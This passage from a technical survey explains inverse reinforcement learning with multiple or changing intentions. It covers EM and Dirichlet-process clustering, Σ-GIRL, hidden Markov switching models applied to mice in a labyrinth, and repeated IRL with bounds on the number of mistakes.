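EM needs K in advance. Surplus clusters were harmless copies in the puddle world, but a researcher had to inspect them by hand to see that. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed K with a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that allows any number of clusters. The grouping follows the Chinese restaurant rule, named after an image of customers who tend to join the fuller tables. Given the current grouping of the other M − 1 trajectories, a trajectory

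- joins existing cluster k with probability n_k / (M − 1 + α), where n_k is the number of other trajectories in it;
- opens a new cluster with probability α / (M − 1 + α).

The concentration parameter α controls how likely new clusters are to form. If α = 1 and nine of ten trajectories are split six and three between two clusters, the tenth has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the larger cluster, 0.3 of joining the smaller one and 0.1 of starting a new one.

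Choi and Kim combined this rule with the likelihood in a Metropolis-Hastings sampler. For each trajectory, the sampler proposes a cluster using the rule, and if the cluster is new, it draws a reward from a prior. It accepts the proposal with probability min(1, L′/L), where L′ and L are the trajectory's probabilities under the proposed and current rewards. If the proposed reward makes the trajectory a quarter as probable as before, the sampler accepts the move 25% of the time. It then updates each cluster's reward r by proposing

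r + (τ²/2) ∇ log f(r) + τε,

where f(r) is the prior times the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories, τ is a step size and ε is random noise. A second accept-or-reject test, which corrects for the uneven proposals, keeps the samples faithful to the posterior.

Choi and Kim also use the samples to estimate a reward for a new trajectory. They average the cluster rewards, as EM does, but add a reward fitted to the new trajectory alone, with a weight that grows with α. A demonstrator with a new goal therefore does not have to fit an existing cluster.

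They compared the methods on a simulated three-lane road with three drivers. Two liked high speed, one preferring the left lane and the other the right. The third drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. Each driver provided three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten sets of demonstrations.

| Method | Clusters found | Value difference, original trajectories | Value difference, new trajectory |
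|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Even when given the correct number of clusters, K, EM did much worse than learning separate rewards without clustering. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often gave drivers with different goals the same reward, which is negative transfer caused by wrong labels. The Dirichlet process did better than both, by a larger margin over EM.

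Another test used the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories from each of four players. The Dirichlet process found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's between two clusters. The inferred rewards matched the playing styles. For example, the coin collector's cluster had a weight of 1.00 for collecting coins and −0.81 for killing enemies. EM's clusters did not match the players with K = 4 or K = 8, even after 100 restarts.

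With a Dirichlet process, the researcher still influences the number of clusters through the choice of α. When α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 4.2 for 36 trajectories and 8.8 for 3,600. Strong data can outweigh the prior, but short demonstrations may not.

### Cheaper updates and neural rewards

Every M-step solves K full IRL problems, even though the memberships will change again in the next round. Rajasekaran and colleagues instead took a single gradient step on each reward per round. A small enough step still raises the lower bound, so the likelihood climbs towards a local optimum. They used the Chinese restaurant rule so that each demonstration could be assigned to a new cluster with a random reward. To limit the number of clusters, they redrew each demonstration's memberships at random from its current probabilities, which tends to eliminate clusters with little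 support.

On a small grid with three rewards and one trajectory for each, their method took 7 iterations on average to find the right number of clusters, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. For the aggressive and evasive cars, their method started with many clusters and reduced them to two in fewer than 20 iterations. Ordinary EM with K = 2 often put every demonstration in one cluster and stayed there. Values of α between 3 and 10 gave similar results, but at very low values the method got stuck in local optima.

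Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of features, which cannot express every goal. For example, in one test environment from *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021), each cell of a 32×32 grid has one of two colours. Under one intention, a cell is worth 5 if exactly four cells in its neighbourhood have the first colour, −10 if five do, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the individual colours gives these rewards.

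Their reward model is a neural network with a shared base and a separate output, or head, for each intention. The base turns the features of a state into new features, and each head computes a weighted sum of the new features. Demonstrations of every intention train the base, while each head learns the weights for one intention. Opening a new cluster adds a head.

Bighashdel and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a trajectory's intention. Stochastic EM computes the probability of every existing intention and of a new one, then draws one according to those probabilities. Monte Carlo EM proposes an intention using the Chinese restaurant rule and accepts it with a probability that depends on the likelihood ratio, as in Choi and Kim's sampler. Each iteration of Monte Carlo EM is faster because it doesn't evaluate every intention, but stochastic EM needed fewer iterations and took less time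 overall. Stochastic EM also learned slightly better rewards.

Both versions had clearly lower value differences than the methods of Babeş-Vroman and Choi, especially in the two environments with nonlinear rewards. The advantage persisted when Bighashdel and colleagues rearranged the environments at random and reused the inferred rewards. They also varied the true number of intentions from one to six. Networks with a fixed two or five heads did worse when the number of heads didn't match the number of intentions, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the number of intentions. The best α was between 0.5 and 1, and a higher α produced more clusters and larger value differences.

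### Local optima and a warm start

EM can fail even with the correct K, partly because it starts from a random point. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that solutions with nearly the same likelihood can have rewards of very different quality. Restarting EM several times and keeping the most likely solution may therefore not be enough.

They proposed a better starting point, which takes three steps to compute:

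1. Add up the discounted features along each trajectory, and group the resulting vectors with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means.
2. Set each intention's share to the fraction of trajectories in its group.
3. Set its reward weights either to the group's average feature vector or to the result of running IRL on the group.

EM then continues from there. Once the features have been shifted to average zero, the group's average feature vector can serve as reward weights because it gives positive weight to whatever the group encounters more than average.

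Snoswell and colleagues proved that this start is close to a solution of EM when the groups are sufficiently separate. Let φ(τ) be the feature vector of trajectory τ. For a typical trajectory τ of a group, any other typical trajectory τ_a of the same group, and any trajectory τ_b outside the group, the condition requires

φ(τ) · (φ(τ_a) − φ(τ_b)) ≥ d, for some d > 0.

Suppose the features are kilometres of motorway and of local street, measured relative to the average trip. If the typical motorway trip is (3, −2) and the typical street trip is (−3, 2), the left side is (3, −2) · (6, −4) = 26. The proof also requires each group's typical trajectories to be close together, and allows a minority of atypical trajectories within limits. If k-means misplaces a fraction δ of the trajectories, the average change in memberships in the next EM round is bounded by a quantity that approaches 2δ exponentially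 fast as d grows. A small change in memberships only means that EM has almost settled at a local optimum, which may not be the best one, so the theorem does not guarantee accurate rewards.

To measure the accuracy of a set of rewards, Snoswell and colleagues had to match the learned rewards with the true ones, even when their numbers or shares differed. They let e_ij be the value difference when learned reward j replaces true reward i, and looked for the pairing weights w_ij that minimise

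Σ_i Σ_j w_ij e_ij,

where the weights for each true reward add up to its share, and so do the weights for each learned reward. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses to several shops. For example, suppose two true rewards have equal shares and EM finds three rewards with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first matches one true reward perfectly, and the others have value differences of 1 and 2 with the remaining true reward. If all other pairings are worse, the total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Unlike an average over demonstrations, this measure does not depend on which trajectories happen to be in the test set.

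The main experiment used a grid with lanes of three elements, such as water, dirt and grass. Each of three intentions preferred a different element. Snoswell and colleagues generated 100 random grids, with 100 demonstrations on each.

| Start | EM iterations | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error (0 is perfect) | Matched value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
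| Warm, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Warm, IRL on each group | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels given | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Running IRL on each group gave rewards almost as good as those learned with the labels known. It cut the matched value difference by 45% compared with a random start, but the likelihood barely changed.

Snoswell and colleagues then modelled taxi drivers in Porto on a road network with 292,604 segments. A preliminary clustering suggested three intentions. Starting from the results of IRL on each group reduced the average time to convergence from 198 minutes to 68, but starting from the average features increased it to 243. They attribute the slowdown to groups that overlap too much to meet the separation condition. All the starts gave similar likelihoods and largely similar rewards, so the IRL start saved time here without clearly improving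 the result. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits.

### Clustering without a simulator

These methods all need a model of the dynamics or at least a simulator, and most repeatedly solve planning problems. Σ-GIRL, introduced by Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, uses only the recorded demonstrations. It relies on the fact that a small change to an optimal policy has no first-order effect on expected reward.

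For example, suppose a driver cares about time and fuel. At the driver's usual speed, going slightly faster would save 2 units of time and use 1 more unit of fuel for each unit of speed. If that speed is optimal, the weighted effects must cancel, so twice the weight on time equals the weight on fuel. With weights that sum to one, time gets 1/3 and fuel 2/3. We can calculate these weights without trying another speed on the road.

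In general, the method fits a policy with parameters θ to each demonstrator's recorded actions, then uses the same recordings to estimate a matrix J of how the expected total of each feature changes with each parameter. The reward weights ω should satisfy Jω = 0, but because the estimate of J is noisy, there may be no exact solution. Σ-GIRL treats the estimate as the true matrix plus normally distributed noise, and looks for the weights ω and corrected matrix M that make the estimate most likely, subject to Mω = 0. The fit gives a likelihood for each demonstrator's data under any ω, which is all EM needs to form clusters.

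Ramponi and colleagues assume that the researcher knows K and which demonstrator produced each trajectory. They therefore group demonstrators rather than single trajectories, which is an easier problem than the one Babeş-Vroman and colleagues posed. In a puddle world, their method took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the 2011 method, and it grouped the demonstrators more accurately.

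They also applied it to 14 Twitter accounts and 468,304 tweets by the accounts they followed. The 2011 method could not run on this data because it needs access to the environment. With K = 3, one cluster had a weight of 0.78 on the popularity of the tweets its members reposted. Its four accounts belonged to a bot, a company and two HR managers. Another cluster contained six people who rarely used Twitter. The groups are plausible, but nobody knows the users' true rewards. The data also depended on the assumption that users see each available tweet with 1% probability.

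In a later case study, Σ-GIRL grouped ten people who had driven in a highway simulator for a total of 5.5 hours into four clusters (K = 4). Three drivers kept right except to overtake, five mainly avoided being held up by slower cars, and the other two each had a cluster to themselves. Researchers then trained a new policy on each cluster's inferred reward. These policies generally scored higher on those rewards than the human drivers did, except in one cluster, where training failed to find a good policy.

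The same idea can group one demonstrator's decisions by year. The operators of the dam on Lake Como balance flood protection against water supply, and their daily decisions were recorded from 1946 to 2010. A version of Σ-GIRL that groups only consecutive years divided the record into five periods. The weight on avoiding floods was 0.33 from 1960 to 1988 and 0.94 from 1989 to 2002, after a record flood in 1987. From 2003, after a drying trend, most of the weight was on avoiding drought. These dates fit the history quite well, though the researchers chose five periods partly because that division was easiest to interpret. Goals can also change within a trajectory, which requires a different model.

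### Shared goals or shared habits

A cluster of similar demonstrations may reflect a habit instead of a goal. Suppose two commuters want only to reach the office, and two routes are equally good. Under a single reward, a soft-optimal policy takes each route half the time. If one commuter always takes the first route and the other always takes the second, giving each a separate reward with a bonus for their usual route can raise the probability of every trip from one half to almost one. Over ten trips, this makes each commuter's record about 1,000 times more likely, so maximising the likelihood favours two intentions even though the commuters share one goal. Restricting the features to travel time and cost prevents this because the rewards then can't favour a particular route, but a neural network with detailed map features can easily represent such a bonus.

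Clusters can also appear when the behaviour doesn't come from maximising a reward. Rajasekaran and colleagues used a robot simulator to produce 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives with a rule that simply pulls the car towards its goal and pushes it away from obstacles. Their method still found an evasive cluster of 21 drives and an aggressive one of 19, and put the other ten in three small clusters. They treat the small clusters as inconsistent demonstrations that the method usefully set aside. An equally reasonable reading is that the method groups consistent behaviour, whatever causes it.

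Ramponi and colleagues answer the objection by testing whether a method can group different behaviours that serve the same goal. In their puddle world, three demonstrators avoided the puddles. One always started by going up, another by going down, and the third chose at random. All three policies were optimal for the same reward, and Σ-GIRL learned to group them together. The grouping also improved the inferred reward. Data from the demonstrator who always started by going up were not enough to recover the correct weights, but combining them with data from the one who always started by going down was enough.

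The highway study provides similar evidence from human drivers. K-means clustering of the drivers' average features grouped two who preferred speed with the three who kept right. It also separated one driver who preferred speed from others with the same inferred goal. Policies copied from one driver often failed to predict the actions of others in the same Σ-GIRL cluster, so the clusters did not simply collect people who drove alike. It is harder to establish whether their goals were really the same, because the inferred weights depend on the three features the researchers chose.

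The objection matters less for predicting tomorrow's route, which only requires that people keep their habits, than for planning for a closed road, which requires knowing their goals. A better test of the inferred rewards is therefore to change the environment and see whether they still lead to good decisions. Bighashdel and colleagues' neural rewards passed this test in simulation, where the true rewards were known. The objection is also weaker under Mone and colleagues' broader definition of an intention, which covers strategies as well as goals.

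Some demonstrations fit several goals equally well. A path that happens to avoid the puddles could come from a demonstrator who dislikes them or one who ignores them. In *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) found that existing clustering methods could not recover the rewards when intentions shared some of their demonstrations. They proposed a clustering method that separates the overlapping demonstrations, and it outperformed the earlier methods in their experiments.

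## Goals that change within a single demonstration, from 2012

EM clustering and its successors model each trajectory as having a single intention, which fails when the demonstrator changes goals partway through. Suppose a commuter's record for one day contains three steps along a street towards the office, followed by three steps back towards home. One intention gives a step towards the office a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2. The record has the same probability under both, 0.8³ × 0.2³ = 0.004, so the E-step gives each intention a membership of one half. The M-step then fits both rewards to the same mixture of steps. If this is the only record, both intentions end up giving each direction a probability of 0.5.

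Fitting one reward to positions on the street has the same result. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the current state, so a commuter who passes a corner in one direction in the morning and the other in the evening appears to wander at random.

### Subgoals and local rewards

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned an intention to every step instead of every trajectory. Each intention is a subgoal, with a positive reward at one state and zero everywhere else. Their sampler redraws the subgoal of one step at a time while keeping the others fixed. It picks existing subgoal j with probability proportional to

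n_j × π(a|s, g_j),

where n_j is the number of other steps assigned to that subgoal and π(a|s, g_j) is the probability of the recorded action for someone heading there. As in the Chinese restaurant rule, a step can also open a new subgoal. The sampler considers only states that the demonstrator visited, so it can solve all the planning problems in advance. On a grid with 400 states this took 15 seconds, after which each round took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for three methods that fit a single reward.

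In the most informative test, the demonstrator left a starting square, visited three other places and returned. The single-reward methods never learned to predict these steps, while the sampler found all four subgoals. The sampler also performed as well as the other methods on demonstrations based on a single reward.

The sampler ignores the order of the steps, so it can't use neighbouring steps to interpret an ambiguous one. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, used that order in a model where the demonstrator can switch between rewards. For example, a driver taking the motorway to lunch may change route when an electronic toll comes into effect. The probability of switching from reward i to reward j in state s is proportional to exp(ω_ij · φ(s)), where φ(s) lists features of the place, such as the toll, and ω_ij gives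 their weights. With these weights, the model can predict switching in places the demonstrator never visited. It predicted behaviour better on simulated and real data than the 2011 clustering method, which is the special case without switching.

### A Markov chain over intentions

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which uses a simpler rule for switching. Each of its K intentions has its own reward and policy π_i. The demonstrator starts with intention i with probability Π_i, and at each later step moves from intention i to intention j with probability Λ_ij. The next intention depends only on the current one, so the intentions form a Markov chain. An observer sees the states and actions but not the intentions, so this is a hidden Markov model.

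A record of n steps has K^n possible sequences of intentions. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them. Its forward pass computes α_t(i), the joint probability of the actions up to step t and of intention i at that step:

α_1(i) = Π_i π_i(a_1|s_1), and α_t(i) = π_i(a_t|s_t) Σ_j α_{t−1}(j) Λ_ji.

The backward pass starts at the last step with β_n(i) = 1 and computes the probability of the later actions, given intention i at step t:

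β_t(i) = Σ_j Λ_ij π_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) β_{t+1}(j).

The probability of intention i at step t, given the whole record, is then

α_t(i) β_t(i) / Σ_k α_t(k) β_t(k).

Suppose the commuter's two intentions are equally likely at the start and each continues to the next step with probability 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the action probabilities are the same everywhere on the street.

| Step | Direction | Probability of the office intention, forward pass only | Probability of the office intention, both passes |
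|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Office | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | Office | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Home | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Home | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 6 | Home | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After step 4, the forward pass still assigns the highest probability to the office, because one step towards home could be a mistake. Steps 5 and 6 also go towards home, and the backward pass uses them to revise the estimate for step 4. If they had gone towards the office instead, the probability of the office intention at step 4 would have been 0.89. The model can therefore distinguish a mistake from a change of intention, provided that the change lasts for several steps.

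The M-step updates the chain and the rewards separately. The new Λ_ij is the expected number of switches from i to j, divided by the expected number of steps in i from which a switch was possible. The record contains 0.86 expected switches from office to home and 2.90 such steps in the office intention, so the switching probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The new office reward should predict a step towards the office 85% of the time.

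To fit each reward, Zhu and colleagues draw a subset of the steps, including each step with the probability that it belongs to that intention. They estimate the policy π̂ by counting actions in this subset, then compute

μ(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum is over next states and the maximum is over next actions. The reward must satisfy

r(s,a) = μ(s,a) + the average of r(s,b) − μ(s,b) over the other actions b.

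The equations are linear and can be solved by least squares, one state at a time. The method then recomputes Q from the new rewards and repeats until the values stop changing. This is faster than maximum entropy IRL, which solves a new planning problem for every trial reward. A second version learns from recorded transitions and doesn't need the dynamics.

The equations require r and μ to differ by the same amount for every action in a state, but they don't determine that amount. The usual least-squares solution chooses it so that the rewards in each state average zero. This familiar ambiguity of one number per state occurs for every intention, so an inferred reward map partly reflects the solver's convention.

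### Mice in a labyrinth

Animals are a natural application because their thirst and tiredness change over time and nobody can ask them about their goals. Much of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which two cohorts of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 nodes. One cohort was thirsty and could drink at a port at one end of the maze, at most once every 90 seconds. The other had no water restriction and no port.

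Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change smoothly. Their reward at time t is

r_t(s) = Σ_k w_k(t) u_k(s),

where u_k is a goal map that scores every node and w_k(t) is its current weight. A prior keeps each weight close to its value one step earlier. The method improves the maps with the weights fixed, then the weights with the maps fixed, and repeats.

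They used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, then fitted the model to 80% of each set. For the thirsty mice, the model recovered a water map and a home map, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. For the other mice, it recovered a home map and a map that rewarded exploring. The model predicted actions in the held-out trajectories far better than two methods with a fixed reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers smoothly varying rewards, though it checks them only in discrete environments.

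All the trajectories in a cohort share the same weights at each moment, so dynamic IRL describes the average trip. If the mice switched goals abruptly from water to home, each at a different time, the shared weights would still change gradually.

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the same trajectories and predicted the held-out ones better. They used a score that penalises extra parameters to choose the number of intentions, which was two for each cohort. The thirsty mice usually began with an intention that led to the water port and later switched to one that led back to the entrance. The reverse switch was less likely.

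Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. However, their method also differs from dynamic IRL in other ways: it infers a separate sequence of intentions for each trip, scores actions as well as places, and uses a different solver. In their simulated grid world, it beat dynamic IRL even when both had only one intention. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the method as a whole, but weak evidence that mice change goals abruptly.

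They also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts over 64 sessions. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the spouts switched after a mouse had learned which one to use. Each state consisted of the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. The model predicted choices much better with three intentions than with one.

| Inferred intention | Typical behaviour | Correct choices |
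|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after water, switches after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Stays after water, chooses at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switches after every choice | 56% |

The exploration intention mostly appeared just after the spout changed and lasted only a few trials. A thirsty mouse presumably wants water throughout, so these intentions look more like strategies than goals. They fit Mone and colleagues' broad definition of an intention, but they are not evidence that what the mice found rewarding had changed.

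### Adding history

A Markov chain does not track how long a mouse has gone without water. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL, which adds history to both switching and reward. The probability of switching depends on the animal's location as well as its current intention, and the reward depends on the last L states. A mouse at the water port can therefore be more likely to switch to another goal, and it can receive less reward for staying there than for arriving.

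Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's movements into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, compared with about 20 in the earlier studies. SWIRL found three intentions: seeking water, returning home and exploring. Predictions on held-out data improved when the model let switching depend on location, and improved again when it let the reward depend on two states instead of one. For a mouse at the water port while exploring, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because the port would not give more water for 90 seconds.

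Using three or four states improved the predictions further but barely changed the inferred intentions. The computation required grows quickly with longer histories, since two positions in a 127-node maze already give 16,129 combinations.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the Markov chain with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the trajectory at every step and outputs a probability for each intention. On the 238 trajectories, the model's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. The model also divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

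The better score may be misleading, because the network receives the current action as well as the state. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, one intention predicts left 90% of the time, and the other predicts right 90% of the time. A network that receives the turn as input can choose the matching intention and give every turn a probability of nearly 90%, though nobody could predict the turn beforehand with better than 50% accuracy. SWIRL's score doesn't have this advantage, because its forward pass weighs the intentions before using the current action. This may also help explain why the network's score kept rising with the number of intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six.

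### One reward with a memory

A single reward could produce the same behaviour if it depended on history. For example, if the state includes whether the mouse has drunk recently, a fixed reward can favour the port before a drink and the entrance afterwards. Michini and How acknowledged that a single reward with a temporal element could explain their loop, but considered such a reward more complex than a list of subgoals.

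Nguyen and colleagues argue that this reduction isn't always possible. A driver who learns about a toll only on reaching it, and doesn't know how likely tolls are, cannot include future switches in a plan. In their model, the driver prepares a separate policy for each reward and switches between them while driving.

The two explanations therefore differ in foresight. A switching demonstrator plans as if its current goal will last, while a demonstrator with one history-dependent reward plans for what comes next. Suppose a thirsty mouse is three steps from each of two water ports. The first port is two steps from home and the second is six. Returning home after a drink earns a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A mouse that values only water is indifferent between the ports. A mouse that also values returning home gains an extra 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 from the first port and 10 × 0.9⁹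 = 3.9 from the second, so a soft-optimal policy would choose the first about 88% of the time.

The labyrinth had only one port, so it could not provide this test. The published comparisons don't separate the explanations either. Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL with a single reward that depends only on the current state and action, and gave history only to models with several intentions. They did not test a single reward with the same history. The intentions remained stable when Ke and colleagues increased the history from two states to four, which slightly favours switching, but four states may be too few to represent thirst.

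### What held-out prediction can settle

A mouse's true reward is unknown, so these studies evaluate their models by predicting held-out actions. This is a fair test of whether a model fits more than noise, and the results are strong evidence against a single fixed reward that depends only on location.

Predictive accuracy cannot distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy, and it is also a poor guide to the number of goals. Using data from the same thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues reported two goal maps, Zhu and colleagues two intentions, and Ke and colleagues three. Adding a fourth intention to SWIRL mainly split exploration into two similar parts. The researchers chose these numbers partly because the results were easiest to interpret.

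Some of the held-out scores are also optimistic. Ashwood and colleagues used held-out trajectories to choose their model's settings. Zhu and colleagues ran their method from ten random starts on the labyrinth data and kept the run with the best test score. A third set of trajectories, used only for final scoring, would have avoided both problems.

Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of 300 short actions such as sniffing and grooming. In this data, adding history to the reward made predictions worse, perhaps because merging repeated actions had distorted the timing. The inferred rewards for five intentions correlated with levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement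 Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution of rewards instead of a single value, found a correlation of about 0.3 between the average inferred reward and dopamine. These correlations are encouraging, but potential shaping can raise or lower them without changing any predicted action.

Changing the animal's needs would be a more direct test. If a mouse drinks just before entering the maze, a model whose reward depends on thirst predicts that the mouse will be less interested in the port from the first step, while a Markov chain with fixed starting probabilities predicts no change.

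## One person's standing preferences across many tasks, from 2017

In the models described so far, a new goal means a new reward. But a person who stops commuting and goes shopping still wants to avoid accidents, save money and be polite. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the reward in task t into two parts:

R_t + θ\*.

The learner knows the task reward R_t, which changes from task to task, but must infer the standing reward θ\*, which is the same in every task. For example, a designer can easily write a reward for parking a car in a given space, but a car that maximises only that reward might box in its neighbours. Courtesy to other drivers is harder to write down and matters on every trip.

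Li and Burdick's baseline reward also stays the same across tasks, but their method has to infer the task-specific parts as well. Adding any amount to the baseline and subtracting it from every task's part leaves the totals unchanged, so their method needs a penalty to determine the split between them. Knowing R_t removes this ambiguity.

### What one task leaves open

Suppose a shortcut across a flower bed would earn a walker 1 extra unit of task reward, and the walker goes around. If the walker makes no mistakes, the standing penalty for trampling flowers is at least 1, but it could be 100. This one walk therefore isn't enough to predict whether the same person would take the shortcut when late for a train, when it would earn 5 units. A walk that passes no flower beds gives no information about the penalty.

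Other tasks can narrow the range. Amin and colleagues proved that two standing rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. To see why, suppose the standing reward θ exceeds another, θ′, by more in one state than in a second state, and set the task reward to −θ′. A person with standing reward θ′ then has a total reward of zero everywhere and doesn't care what happens. A person with θ strictly prefers one of the two states, so an environment that offers a choice between them reveals the difference.

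### Learning from corrections

In repeated IRL, the learner acts on the person's behalf and receives a demonstration only after a mistake. Each task has three steps:

1. The learner sees the environment and the task reward, and proposes a policy.
2. The person works out how much worse this policy is than the best one, according to R_t + θ\*.
3. If the loss is more than ε, the person demonstrates the best policy, and the learner has made one mistake.

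The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible, which doesn't always require knowing θ\*. If the same task recurs, the learner can repeat the demonstrated policy.

The algorithm describes each policy by a vector x, which lists the expected discounted time in each state, or the expected discounted total of each feature. The value of a policy is then (R_t + θ\*) · x. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains θ\* and acts optimally for its centre c. Suppose the learner proposes x and the person corrects it to x\*. Two facts follow:

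(R_t + θ\*) · (x\* − x) > ε, because the mistake cost more than ε;

(R_t + c) · (x\* − x) ≤ 0, because x was optimal for the centre.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) > ε.

The task reward cancels, so a correction in any task shows which side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre θ\* lies on. The algorithm discards the other half of the ellipsoid, finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half, and moves to the new ellipsoid's centre.

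A commuter's route planner illustrates this in two dimensions. The commuter gives a weight of 0.6 to walking through a park and −0.6 to walking along a main road, but the planner is given only the range of each weight, −1 to 1. It starts with the smallest circle around the square of possible weights, centred at (0, 0). The task reward measures how much time a route saves, and ε is 0.05.

In the first task, a direct street has a task reward of 0.3 and a path through the park has 0. With both weights at 0, the planner chooses the street. The commuter prefers the park, which is worth 0.6, so the algorithm discards all negative park weights. The next two corrections work the same way.

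| Planner's route | Commuter's correction | Weights kept | New centre (park, main road) | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct street, task reward 0.3 | Park, 0 | Park above 0 | (0.47, 0) | 77% |
| Main road, 0.4 | Back street, 0 | Main road below 0 | (0.47, −0.54) | 59% |
| Direct street, 0.5 | Park, 0 | Park above 0.47 | (0.83, −0.54) | 46% |

The third correction moves the centre further from the true weights. This can happen because the algorithm guarantees only that the area shrinks. If the direct street is later worth 0.7, the planner will wrongly choose the park, and the resulting correction will discard park weights above 0.83. The cuts also waste some information. The first correction shows that the park weight is at least 0.3, but the algorithm uses only the fact that it is positive.

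### How many mistakes

With d unknown weights, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because a cut never removes a point whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Amin and colleagues used these two facts to show that the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε),

whatever tasks arrive and in whatever order. For the route planner this is 56 mistakes. For 100 weights and the same ε it is about 135,000, which is too many for anyone to correct.

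Part of this number comes from the ellipsoid, which restores some of the volume that each cut removes. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, studied a map service that recommends routes and observes which ones its users take. They cut through the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged set of possible weights. As *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains, each large error then removes a constant fraction of the volume regardless of the number of dimensions, so the number of such errors grows in proportion to d instead of d².

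No algorithm can do much better if the tasks are chosen to be difficult. In Amin and colleagues' worst case, each task depends on a single weight, and the task reward makes both answers equally likely. Any learner is wrong half the time, and each answer halves the range of only one weight. With 1,000 weights, halving every range once means about 500 mistakes. The number of mistakes therefore grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

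If the learner chooses the tasks, the number of demonstrations needed is of order log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. Amin and colleagues' method uses an environment in which a person in any state can either stay there forever or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. A person who stays in state s reveals that θ\*(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and a person who leaves reveals that it is at most zero. The learner then changes R(s) to test the middle of the remaining range for θ\*(s). Seven demonstrations determine every state's reward to within 0.01.

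The two results differ because a well-chosen task tests every state at once, while a difficult sequence of tasks tests one weight at a time. The result for chosen tasks also relies on the generous assumption that a demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state. A single trajectory would show this only for the state where it began. Real learners also usually can't build any environment they like. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics, which reduced the demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five.

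Amin and colleagues also adapted their algorithm to single trajectories. The person demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach that state. One trajectory is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the algorithm collects a batch of mistakes before each cut. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly as d²/ε².

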